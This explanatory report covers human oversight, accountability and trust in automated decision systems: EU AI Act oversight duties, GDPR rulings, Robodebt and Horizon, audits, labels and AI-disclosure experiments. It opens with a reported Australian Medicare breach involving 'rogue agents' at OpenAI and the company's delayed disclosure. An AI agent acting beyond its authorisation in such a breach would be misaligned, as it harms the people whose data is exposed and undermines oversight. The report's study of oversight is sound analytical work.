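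OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had wanted to understand the facts before contacting those affected. That concern is reasonable, because a hasty report can be wrong, but Kwon accepted that sharing partial information would have been better, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Services Australia could have begun checking its own logs while OpenAI continued its review. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that Kwon apologised and acknowledged that the company has to rebuild trust with Australians.

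The government set up a task force and began moving sensitive Medicare data to new platforms, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026). At the end of September, the government had not determined who was legally responsible for the hack. It has considered mandatory reporting of such incidents, which OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both say they would welcome.

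Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not reported it. Companies have an incentive not to look for such incidents, because a company that searches its records and reports what it finds may lose public trust that it could have kept by not looking. To calibrate their trust well, people should therefore ask how hard a company has looked for incidents, as well as how many it has disclosed.

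No available figures isolate the effect of the late disclosure. The pollster Roy Morgan ranks brands by how much Australians trust and distrust them, and in August it had already reported growing distrust of OpenAI (*Bunnings is Australia’s most trusted brand; but distrust continues to grow*). In the ranking for the 12 months to September, OpenAI was the 12th most distrusted brand, four places worse than in the previous quarter's ranking (Dobbin, 2026, *Bunnings on top but Australians don't trust major supermarkets or tech companies*). But the public learned of the breach only in late September, so nearly all of that period came before the news. Moreover, the ranking measures trust in a company, not in Medicare or Services Australia.

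An experiment could separate the effect of a breach from the effect of reporting it late. Researchers could randomly assign people to four groups. Three groups would read about the same breach, with one told that the company had reported it within two days, another that it had waited three months, and the third nothing about the timing. The fourth group would read about the company without any breach. Comparing the first two groups would show the effect of the delay, and comparing the first with the fourth would show the effect of a promptly reported breach.

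For the older scandals too, the evidence that trust collapsed is mainly testimony, resignations and court defeats. The inquiries were meant to explain what had gone wrong, not to measure public opinion before and after. In the Dutch case, even good polling would be hard to interpret, because the government resigned during the COVID-19 pandemic, which also changed how people felt about the state.

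### Why scandals are a biased sample

Inquiries are good at tracing how an error persists. In all three older cases, officials or judges had evidence against the system years before it lost official support, and the people it harmed had to disprove its calculations with records they often did not have. Organisations that benefited from the system also judged complaints about it. Hour-long experiments cannot reproduce this, because complaints took years to pass through helplines, tribunals and ministries.

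Inquiries cannot show how often automated systems fail, because governments rarely investigate systems that work. Suppose 1,000 public bodies use automated decisions and five of their systems lead to inquiries. The five reports could be identical whether those were the only serious failures or there were 195 others that never attracted enough attention to prompt an inquiry.

A feature that all the scandals share may be a poor warning sign. Suppose ten of 100 systems are seriously faulty, and officials dismiss early complaints about nine of the faulty systems and 81 of the 90 sound ones. Investigators who examined the faulty systems would find dismissed complaints in nine of the ten and might conclude that dismissal predicts serious faults. Yet only nine of the 90 systems with dismissed complaints are faulty, the same 10 per cent as among all the systems. Dismissing complaints may still allow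 faults to persist, but in this example it does not help identify which systems are faulty.

Hindsight makes it harder to judge which warnings deserve attention. A complaint about Horizon in 2003 reached the Post Office among many others, some of them mistaken or dishonest. It looks like an obvious warning now because everyone knows the system was faulty. To make that judgment reliably, researchers would need to follow complaints about a random sample of automated systems, including those that turned out to work.

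## Legal duties of oversight, explanation and appeal

Tribunal appeals did not stop Robodebt, and manual reviews did not protect the Dutch parents whose claims a model had flagged. EU law is meant to make such safeguards work better by setting out what overseers must be able to do and giving affected people rights to an explanation and, in some cases, a review.

### What an overseer must be able to do

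Most of the duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those that score people's creditworthiness, select job applicants or assess claims for benefits. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. When a bank buys a lending model, the company that sells it is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The bank assigns a loan officer to oversee the model.

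The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, and it lists what overseers must be able to do.

| Overseers must be able to | Example for a loan officer | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice malfunctions | Knows that the model is poor for people who have just changed jobs | The provider never tested the model on this group |
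| Stay aware of automation bias | Checks a refusal even though the last forty were sound | Forty more files are waiting |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knows whether a score of 80 means an 80 per cent chance of repayment | The screen shows only the number |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Approves a loan that the model would refuse | The bank penalises overrides |
| Interrupt the system | Halts scoring after a faulty update | Only head office can stop it |

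Three of these five obstacles come from the bank, not the provider. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. The Commission's text of *Article 26* partly fills this gap by requiring deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. But it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources and sets no minimum time per case.

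The duty concerning automation bias is also hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but not whether a tired officer remembers it. Even awareness may not be enough, since training did not fully protect the physicians in Pakistan from flawed recommendations.

Article 14 sets its strictest rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

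Overseers also depend on information that the provider may not have. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with an Italian bank to study hiring tools built on another company's language model. The company that builds the hiring tool must meet the Act's requirements, but it may be unable to get the technical details it needs from the model's developer. The employer then has less information for overseeing the tool.

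In one example of a hiring process, software reads the CVs, scores the applicants and draws up a shortlist, and a recruiter makes the final decision. If 500 people apply and the software shortlists 20, a recruiter who reviews only the shortlist could reject all 20 and still miss a good applicant among the other 480.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The duties in Articles 14 and 26 do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July 2026. The regulation's stated reasons are that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the bodies needed to supervise and assess AI systems.

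| Systems covered by Articles 14 and 26 | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for listed uses, such as credit scoring, hiring and benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |

Private companies may be able to avoid the duties for longer. If a high-risk system is already in use when the rules start to apply, those rules cover it only if its design later changes significantly. A bank that introduces a lending model in November 2027 could therefore keep using it without meeting the requirements, and would have a reason to put off improving it.

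The Omnibus also relaxed a broader duty on organisations, which previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy and now have to take measures to support it. Article 26 still requires training for overseers, but this requirement starts on the later dates.

### When a score counts as a decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. When they rely on a contract or consent, they must let the person ask for human intervention, present their side and contest the decision.

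The word "solely" appears to leave a loophole. If a credit agency calculates a score and a bank employee then signs the refusal, the agency can argue that it made no decision, and the bank can argue that a person made it. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency, was in this position when someone who had been refused a loan asked how it had calculated their score. It described its scoring method in general terms but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

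In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The Court of Justice reasoned that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the scoring agency that knew how the score was produced would have no duty under Article 22, and the bank would lack the information to explain it.

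The ruling makes it harder to avoid the law by having a person sign off on the decision, but courts still have to establish how strongly a bank draws on a score. Comparing applicants just above and just below a cut-off, much as Albright did with risk levels in Kentucky, would be a better test than relying on a high agreement rate alone. If a bank refuses 20 per cent of those who score 601 and 90 per cent of those who score 599, the score is almost certainly causing the refusals, since the two groups should otherwise be nearly identical.

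### What an organisation has to explain

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing about €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to their data. Providing a complex formula is not enough. The agency could instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

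For example, a lender might tell an applicant that it would have approved the loan if they had been in their job for six months instead of two. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must now give the information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's.

The value of such explanations depends on the fault. If Robodebt notices had stated that the department divided a year's pay by 26, many recipients could have seen that the method did not fit their circumstances. A similar explanation would have helped subpostmasters much less, because they could not have found a software fault in Horizon from a description of how it was meant to add up transactions. An accurate explanation can also describe a bad rule. An applicant told that two months in a job was too short does not learn whether people who change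 jobs default more often.

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right covers most of the Act's listed high-risk uses when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it does not require that the decision be fully automated, so it could help a loan applicant whose loan officer gave limited weight to an automated credit score.

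AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that the new right may have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and the GDPR already provides a right to an explanation. The SCHUFA ruling strengthens this argument by widening the GDPR's reach. Article 86 could add most where people play a substantial part in the decision.

It is unclear when people can start to use the right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk will not apply to these uses until December 2027.

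The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation but not to a new decision, so they need another route to appeal, such as the GDPR, national law or the complaints process of the organisation that made the decision.

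Appeals correct only the mistakes that people contest. Suppose a welfare office wrongly refuses 1,000 claims, 50 people appeal and 40 of them win. The appeals system has corrected only 4 per cent of the mistakes, despite an 80 per cent success rate. It would correct far more if the office had to look for other claims with the same fault after each successful appeal. In Robodebt, such a rule could have led from one early tribunal decision to a review of every debt calculated by averaging income.

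### Different rules in Britain and Canada

Britain inherited Article 22 when it left the EU but replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new rules, in force since February 2026, let organisations automate most significant decisions without relying on a contract, a specific law or consent. They keep tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. Organisations must tell people about an automated decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it.

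The British rules apply when a decision involves no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what counts. A signature from someone who never opens the file should not count, but the statute does not define how much attention is enough. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, so loan applicants whose credit score effectively decides the outcome may have less protection in Britain than in the EU.

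Canada's federal government requires more human involvement in automated decisions that could do more harm. Under its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it starts using a system. The assessment places the system at one of four levels, depending partly on how serious and reversible the effects of its decisions could be. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive doesn't cover banks or private employers, and departments largely answer the assessment's questions themselves.

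| Rules | Who must follow them | When they apply | What a person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Companies and public bodies in the EU | Significant decisions made solely by automated means | Usually, review the decision on request |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Providers and deployers in the EU | High-risk systems, from December 2027 at the earliest | Monitor the system, and override or stop it if necessary |
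| British rules | Companies and public bodies | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Review the decision on request |
| Canadian directive | Federal departments | Systems that make or support administrative decisions | Make the final decision at the two highest levels |

The GDPR and the British rules give an organisation fewer duties if a person takes part in the decision. Organisations therefore have an incentive to add a person to the process, even if that person doesn't improve it.

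### Why oversight can protect the system instead of the public

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. The policies assume that people can do this job, although the evidence suggests they cannot. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. A welfare office can answer criticism of its model by pointing out that a caseworker reviews every decision. When a decision is wrong, the office and the software company can both blame the caseworker.

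Green proposes overseeing institutions before they adopt an algorithm. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. It could go ahead only after democratic public review and approval. Under such a rule, the Australian government would have had to defend income averaging in public before sending debt notices.

Evidence from real workplaces only partly supports Green's argument. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges overrode their algorithm badly, but a few judges and the hotline workers in Allegheny County did better. These results undermine the assumption that anyone can oversee an algorithm effectively, but they do not show that people in general cannot. They are still a good reason to ask for proof that oversight works, since nobody could have told from the written policies which groups would succeed.

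Green's proposal has drawbacks too. While an agency gathers evidence, people continue to make the decisions, and they may be less accurate or less fair than the algorithm. If the agency has to justify only the algorithm, it could keep a poor existing process. A fairer rule would require the agency to test the current process as well and use whichever did better. Public review could also favour well-organised groups over benefit claimants, who have little time to attend hearings.

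*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the human operator overseeing a system can be blamed for an accident despite having had limited control over what happened. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Elish discusses the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which early accounts blamed on the operators. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room made it appear closed, because the light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had designed the misleading display.

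The two kinds of responsibility can be hard to separate. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, but also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to address drivers' complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver was at fault, but Uber had relied on a person to watch a car that seldom needed help, which people are known to do badly.

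The AI Act puts its duties on providers and deployers, not on individual overseers. A bank could still discipline an officer who failed to catch a wrong refusal, and use the officer's training certificate as evidence that the bank had met its own duties.

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue in *Humanwashing* that companies and commentators use the phrase "human in the loop" to make systems sound safe, much as greenwashing makes products sound kind to the environment. They trace the idea of a loop to remotely controlled robots, where sensors send information to a controller and the controller sends instructions back to the machine. Loan decisions usually have no such path for sending instructions back.

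The phrase "human in the loop" can also describe procedures that differ in important ways. One bank sends a refusal only after an officer approves it, while another sends every refusal after an hour unless an officer stops it. Both could use the phrase in their advertising, but if no officer is reviewing refusals, the first bank refuses nobody and the second refuses everyone the model rejects.

Wilson and colleagues recommend asking whether the person helps to train the system or to make decisions, how the person affects those decisions, and what evidence shows this. If the person has no evident effect, they consider the phrase likely to be humanwashing. That standard may be too harsh on a small organisation that has never had the means to run a trial, but such an organisation should not present its overseer as a proven safeguard either.

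### An experiment with recruiters and bankers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether they would prevent an AI from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, which stood in for performance in a job. Each also played a game as a borrower who turned a loan of 100 units into 300 and decided how much to repay the lender. The researchers then trained models to predict who would be among the best 30 per cent at each task. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and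 nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. Recruiters earned more if the applicants they chose had solved more sums, and bankers earned more if the applicants they chose had repaid more. Some decided alone, and others saw grades from one of the models and an explanation of how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

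| Group | Professionals | Effect of applicants' gender | Effect of applicants' nationality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 460 | Favoured women | Favoured Germans |
| Fair AI | 474 | Bias against men disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic AI | 477 | Favoured men | Favoured Germans |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, but they relied so little on either that a difference would have been hard to detect. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance and 100 per cent under full compliance.

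Nevertheless, professionals advised by the discriminatory generic AI favoured men, whereas those without AI favoured women. Those with the AI used its advice too little to earn more than the group without it, but they did not filter out its bias.

Gaudeul and colleagues interpret the results as algorithm aversion, because most of the professionals would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. The payments also gave them a reason to accept discrimination, because the generic models were right about 91 or 92 per cent of the time and the fair ones 84.5 per cent. The researchers did not check these figures on a separate set of applicants. A bank that rewards officers only for repayments creates the same conflict between fairness and pay.

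The fair models were fair only in the sense that they left out gender and nationality. If men in the sample earned more than women, a model that used income could still have favoured men. The professionals could also still see nationality on the screen and act on it.

The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices about equally in all three groups. This eases the researchers' worry that prejudiced people might use an unbiased grade as a baseline and then discriminate more precisely, but it also means that the AI did not reduce the influence of those preferences.

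The 13 participants whom the researchers interviewed afterwards tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and for feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that organisations should move from individual oversight to a wider system that monitors outcomes and gives decision-makers data on their own possible biases. Such a system would also supervise the overseers, in keeping with Laux's idea of institutionalised distrust. For instance, a bank could check whether its officers override refusals more often for German applicants than for Italians with similar finances.

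### The case for keeping a person involved

Some reasons for human oversight hold even if it does not improve average accuracy. People may reasonably want to tell their side to someone who can understand it before they lose a home or an income. Hearing them respects their dignity even when the decision stays the same, provided that the listener has the power to overrule the automated score.

Human oversight can also make organisations more accountable because an official, unlike software, can give reasons for a decision, answer questions under oath and lose a job for acting badly. The risk that officials become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little control over, is a reason to match responsibility to control rather than to remove people altogether. For example, if a manager allows caseworkers only three minutes per file, the manager should answer for the resulting mistakes.

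The best practical argument for human oversight is that a person may catch rare but very serious errors. In September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would involve far more than five, noted that radar did not confirm the launches, and reported a false alarm. He was right, since sunlight on clouds had triggered the warning. This one case does not show how often overseers catch such errors, but average accuracy can be the wrong measure when a single error could be disastrous.

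The same applies to smaller harms. Suppose overseers of a benefits system change 100 correct decisions, each costing the claimant €200 before somebody corrects it. They also stop one mistaken demand for €100,000, like the bill Chermaine Leysner received. They have made 99 more mistakes than they prevented, but reduced the total harm by €80,000.

Like the hotline workers, Petrov had information from outside the faulty system, enough experience to recognise an implausible result, and the authority to disagree. A loan officer is in a similar position if they can telephone an employer, have assessed loans without the model and face no penalty for a reasonable override, but not if they see only the score and two buttons. The mid-Atlantic judges show that even good conditions do not guarantee effective oversight.

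### What a test of effective oversight would have to measure

Regulators can easily check whether a company has appointed and trained an overseer. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, argues that this is a poor substitute for checking whether the overseer can do the job, because Article 14 requires an overseer to be able to oversee the system, not just to be present. Bauer cites a randomised study of 40 clinicians by Wang and colleagues (2023), in which automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors clinicians made with AI assistance.

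A useful test of oversight would start with known mistakes by the system and follow each one until somebody corrects it or the harm occurs. Suppose a lending model makes 100 mistakes. The officer notices 60 of them and objects to 45, but the bank changes only 30 decisions before the letters go out. Oversight has corrected 30 per cent of the mistakes. Better explanations might help with the 40 that the officer missed, but not with the 15 that the officer noticed and did not object to, or the 15 that the bank did not correct in time despite the officer's objections.

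The test also has to count correct decisions that overseers wrongly change. If the same officer turned 50 correct decisions into wrong ones, oversight would have added 20 mistakes overall. Signal detection analysis can separate an officer's skill in spotting errors from a general tendency to object. The test should weigh each mistake by the harm it causes. It should also report results separately for groups such as women and men, because an overseer could improve the overall result while making decisions less fair.

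To find out whether the person improves the decisions, researchers would compare the system alone, the person alone and the two together on similar cases. They would need to test under the normal workload, with the usual screens and the usual penalties for overrides, because an officer who performs well on 20 files in a quiet training room may behave differently with 200 files and a deadline. The comparison would also have to continue past the first few months, since overseers may lose skill or grow less watchful as they get used to the system.

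Rare errors are the hardest to test for. If an overseer catches all 30 serious errors in a test, the true rate of missed errors could still be almost 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. To show the rate is below 1 per cent, the overseer would have to catch about 300 in a row. If serious errors occur once in 1,000 cases, it would take about 300,000 cases for 300 to occur naturally. Organisations can plant errors to test overseers sooner, but frequent errors may make people more alert than they are in ordinary work. A bank could instead plant a few each month and combine the results from many officers over several years.

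Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, suggests a financial alternative. A provider that keeps capable people ready to step in could promise to pay clients a large sum if the system fails and nobody corrects the failure. A provider that only claims to have such people would find the promise too expensive. The idea comes from a mathematical model, not a trial, and would work only if courts were willing to enforce such promises. The promise protects the client that bought the service, so a loan applicant would benefit only if it also covered harm to applicants.

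## Audits, certificates, labels and disclosure

A bank that has tested its lending model and the officers who oversee it knows the results, but its customers do not. They depend on assurance, which is evidence about a system from audits, standards, certificates or published documentation. Assurance can improve the calibration of trust only if somebody tests the system on what matters to the people who depend on it and reports the result truthfully. Those people must also notice and understand the report, then rely on the system more if the result was good and less if it was bad.

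A failure at any step wastes the work done before it. Suppose 100 banks use lending models that misjudge people who have just changed jobs. Auditors detect the fault in 80 of the models but report it for only 60. Loan officers at 30 of those 60 banks read and understand the report, and officers at 15 start checking the affected files. Lending decisions therefore improve at only 15 of the 80 banks where auditors found the fault.

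### What the instruments examine

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance. It divides risk management into four functions. A bank applying it to a lending model would decide who is responsible for the model (govern), identify whom it could harm (map), test it on those people (measure), and fix or withdraw it if the results were bad (manage). NIST sets no pass mark and issues no certificates, so a loan applicant learns little from a bank's claim to follow the framework.

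Companies can be certified to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI systems, so customers who take it as proof that a system is accurate have misunderstood it. An auditor checks whether the company has assigned responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects the problems it finds. A bank could qualify even if its model were wrong in 30 per cent of cases, provided it had measured the error rate, judged it acceptable and recorded its reasons.

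AI developers publish system cards with new models to report how the models performed in tests of their abilities, safeguards and dangerous behaviour. These cards contain more direct evidence about the system than a management certificate does. But the developer usually chooses the tests and writes the card, which can run to more than a hundred pages, so few customers will read it. The card also covers a general-purpose model, not the lending tool that a bank builds on it, so good results do not show that the tool is fair to people who have just changed jobs.

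Three US states now require developers of the most advanced models to publish some of this information. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement, the first that any state has imposed on these developers.

| State | In force from | Main duties of large frontier developers |
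|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York (RAISE Act) | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois (SB 315) | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

Incident reports can reveal faults that tests missed. OpenAI waited at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach before it told the Australian government, so it would have missed both reporting deadlines if these laws had covered the breach. Independent audits should make it harder for a developer to misreport its own safety work. But an auditor who checks only whether a developer follows its own framework could approve a developer whose framework is weak. The laws do not cover ordinary credit models, which will come under the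 AI Act's oversight duties in the EU.

### Auditors who depend on their clients

An independent auditor may still have a reason to please the company that pays for the audit. *Trust and Transparency in AI* (McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK whose companies use AI. Some described auditors discussing their findings with a company before writing the official report. Employees' bonuses could depend on getting a certificate, and auditors tended to focus more on whether documents existed than on their quality. Two participants mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve companies.

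The participants came from the researchers' own professional networks, and the certificates they described often covered information security rather than AI. The interviews therefore show how reporting can fail, but not how often AI auditors give in to such pressure.

Lenient auditing makes a certificate less informative. Suppose half of 100 lending models are good, and auditors certify 90 per cent of the good models and 60 per cent of the bad ones. They issue 75 certificates, 45 of them to good models. A customer who sees a certificate should therefore raise the estimated chance that the model is good from 50 to only 60 per cent.

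### Experiments on certification labels

Most label experiments test only the last two steps, whether people understand an assurance and respond to it. De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Black Boxes*, asked people to imagine applying for a job at a company that used an AI system to evaluate applications. In the first experiment, with 128 participants, those who saw a "trustworthy AI" label rated their trust in the system's competence about one point higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to use the system. In a second experiment, a label that listed seven principles of trustworthy AI worked better than a plain one.

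In the third experiment, with 846 people, most of them living in the UK, a label raised trust in the system's competence by about 0.8 points. The effect was similar for hiring and for music recommendations. But the researchers told the comparison group that their system had not received a label, so some of the difference may reflect suspicion of a system that seemed to lack something. People seldom see such a notice in ordinary life.

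MyJob was fictional and participants never saw its decisions, so the researchers varied only the label, not the system's quality. The experiments are good evidence that a label can raise trust, but they cannot show whether it improves calibration. A dishonest company that put the same label on a bad system might gain just as much trust.

Seeing a labelled system also made participants trust an unlabelled one less. Whether this is reasonable depends on why the label is missing. In the example of the 100 lending models, only five of the 25 that failed the audit were good, so distrusting them makes sense. But a model may also lack a label because a small company could not afford an audit, and customers may treat that model as if it had failed one.

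Other studies disagree about whether labels raise trust. *Certification labels for trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), based on 12 interviews and a survey of 302 people, found that labels could ease concerns about privacy and data protection. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally had no effect on trust, except among people who trusted the issuing institution. This fits the argument that public trust in AI depends on the authorities behind it. It may also help explain the larger effects in the third MyJob experiment, where the researchers described the issuer as a specialised foundation with a panel of experts.

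Another possible explanation is a "trust tipping point". According to *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels may work best for moderately trustworthy systems and have less effect for those that people already trust a great deal or hardly at all. Testing this would require measuring trust before showing the label and comparing the label's effect at different starting levels.

Even very strong evidence may have little effect if people do not understand it. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system has a particular property for every possible input. For an automated investment adviser, the property might be:

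for every customer x: if x avoids risk, the adviser recommends a low-risk portfolio to x

Testing the system on a thousand customers could miss the one combination of answers that produces a risky recommendation, but a proof covers every combination. The proof guarantees only the stated property, however, and a low-risk portfolio can still lose money.

Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance. Each had one of four advisers: an automated adviser with no assurance, a certified automated adviser, a formally verified automated adviser, or a certified human adviser. The type of assurance had almost no effect on trust or on the study's outcomes overall, so the higher median investment with the verified adviser is weak evidence that verification made a difference.

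Participants then learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed, and this changed their trust substantially. Yet a single result is weak evidence about an adviser. Suppose a good adviser makes money in 70 per cent of years and a poor one in 50 per cent, and a customer initially thinks their adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. One good year should raise the estimated chance that the adviser is good from 50 to 58 per cent, and one bad year should lower it to about 38 per cent. The advisers were fictional and the researchers made up the outcomes, so this experiment did not vary real quality either.

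The wording of an assurance can change how people see a machine. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, showed 478 people guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change their judgments of specific situations, but it led them to see the AI as more benevolent. This supports Ryan's preference for "reliable", since the cars had no goodwill.

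### Promises about AI in government

Governments often try to win trust by describing the ethical and legal safeguards in their AI projects. In *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest tested whether this works in two survey experiments in Belgium. All participants read about three hypothetical federal projects: finding potholes, selecting tax returns for fraud checks, and predicting where emergency services might be needed at large events. They also read that experts had concerns about privacy and about how hard AI decisions can be to explain.

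In the first experiment, some participants also read that independent lawyers would supervise the projects, that the AI's decisions would always be explainable, or that the government would limit the data it used. In the second, the additional text was a promise of human review, checks for discrimination, or secure records of who had used the data. These assurances made little difference to trust. The promises about discrimination and data security may have helped slightly, but the effect was not robust.

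People's existing attitudes predicted their views of the projects much better. Those who already trusted the government or AI were more positive, and those who worried about privacy were more negative. One participant recalled losing benefits because a computer had mixed up a date of theirs with their mother's. Interviews by the same researchers suggest that campaigning organisations also judge new projects by past scandals, while officials focus on the safeguards in each project.

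The researchers varied only the promises, so the weak response does not show that citizens ignore real improvements. Participants had no evidence that officials would keep the promises, and officials running a bad project could have made the same ones. A better test would introduce a safeguard in randomly chosen welfare offices, publish the number of wrongful decisions it prevented, and measure whether trust rose most where the safeguard worked best. Kleizen and colleagues suggest that ethical guidelines may be more useful for preventing scandals than for winning trust quickly.

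### Telling people that AI is involved

Disclosing AI use can also reduce trust in whoever discloses it. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann with more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned the professor used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less. Gentler wording, such as a statement that a person had reviewed the AI's work, did not prevent the loss of trust.

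Schilke and Reimann's later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, traces the loss of trust to a series of doubts. People who learned that someone had used AI considered the person's way of working less typical, then doubted the person's commitment to the job, and then doubted whether the work was authentic. People can have these doubts without evidence that the work is worse. The doubts may still be reasonable, since a student can want a professor's own opinion of an essay even if the AI would give the same mark.

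In the original experiments, trust also fell further when someone else exposed the AI use than when the user disclosed it. This added penalty may not be enough to encourage honesty. Suppose a designer's clients would rate their trust at 100 if they knew nothing about the AI, 80 if the designer disclosed it, and 60 if someone else exposed it. A designer who wants the highest expected trust will disclose only if the chance of exposure is above 50 per cent. A voluntary rule would then penalise honest designers, while a mandatory rule would work only if there were some way to catch those who stay silent.

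Field evidence shows that disclosure changes behaviour as well as opinions. Irlenbusch reports a randomised experiment by Xu and colleagues (2026) on a truck-sharing platform, where a voice chatbot phoned drivers about orders. When the chatbot identified itself as AI at the start of the call, driver response rates fell by 11 per cent. Making the chatbot sound more human, for example with fillers like "um", made the drop smaller. These sounds gave drivers no evidence that the orders were any better, so any trust they restored was not warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense.

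In other settings, announcing AI attracts people. In a recruitment experiment by Avery and colleagues (2024), also in Irlenbusch's survey, telling candidates that AI would assess them raised women's completion of applications by about 30 percentage points relative to men's, which closed the gap between them. This figure measures the change in the gap, so women's own completion rate may have changed by a different amount. For example, the figure would also be 30 points if women's rate rose from 40 to 60 per cent while men's fell from 70 to 60.

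The women only had to think that AI was fairer than a human recruiter. Avery and colleagues also found that giving evaluators the AI's scores removed the gender gap in assessments, which supports the women's expectation in this case. However, a company with a biased model could make the same announcement and attract the same applicants. In another hiring study (Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2026), AI involvement reduced applications, especially among women who disliked competition. The effect of disclosure therefore depends on what people expect of the AI and the human alternative.

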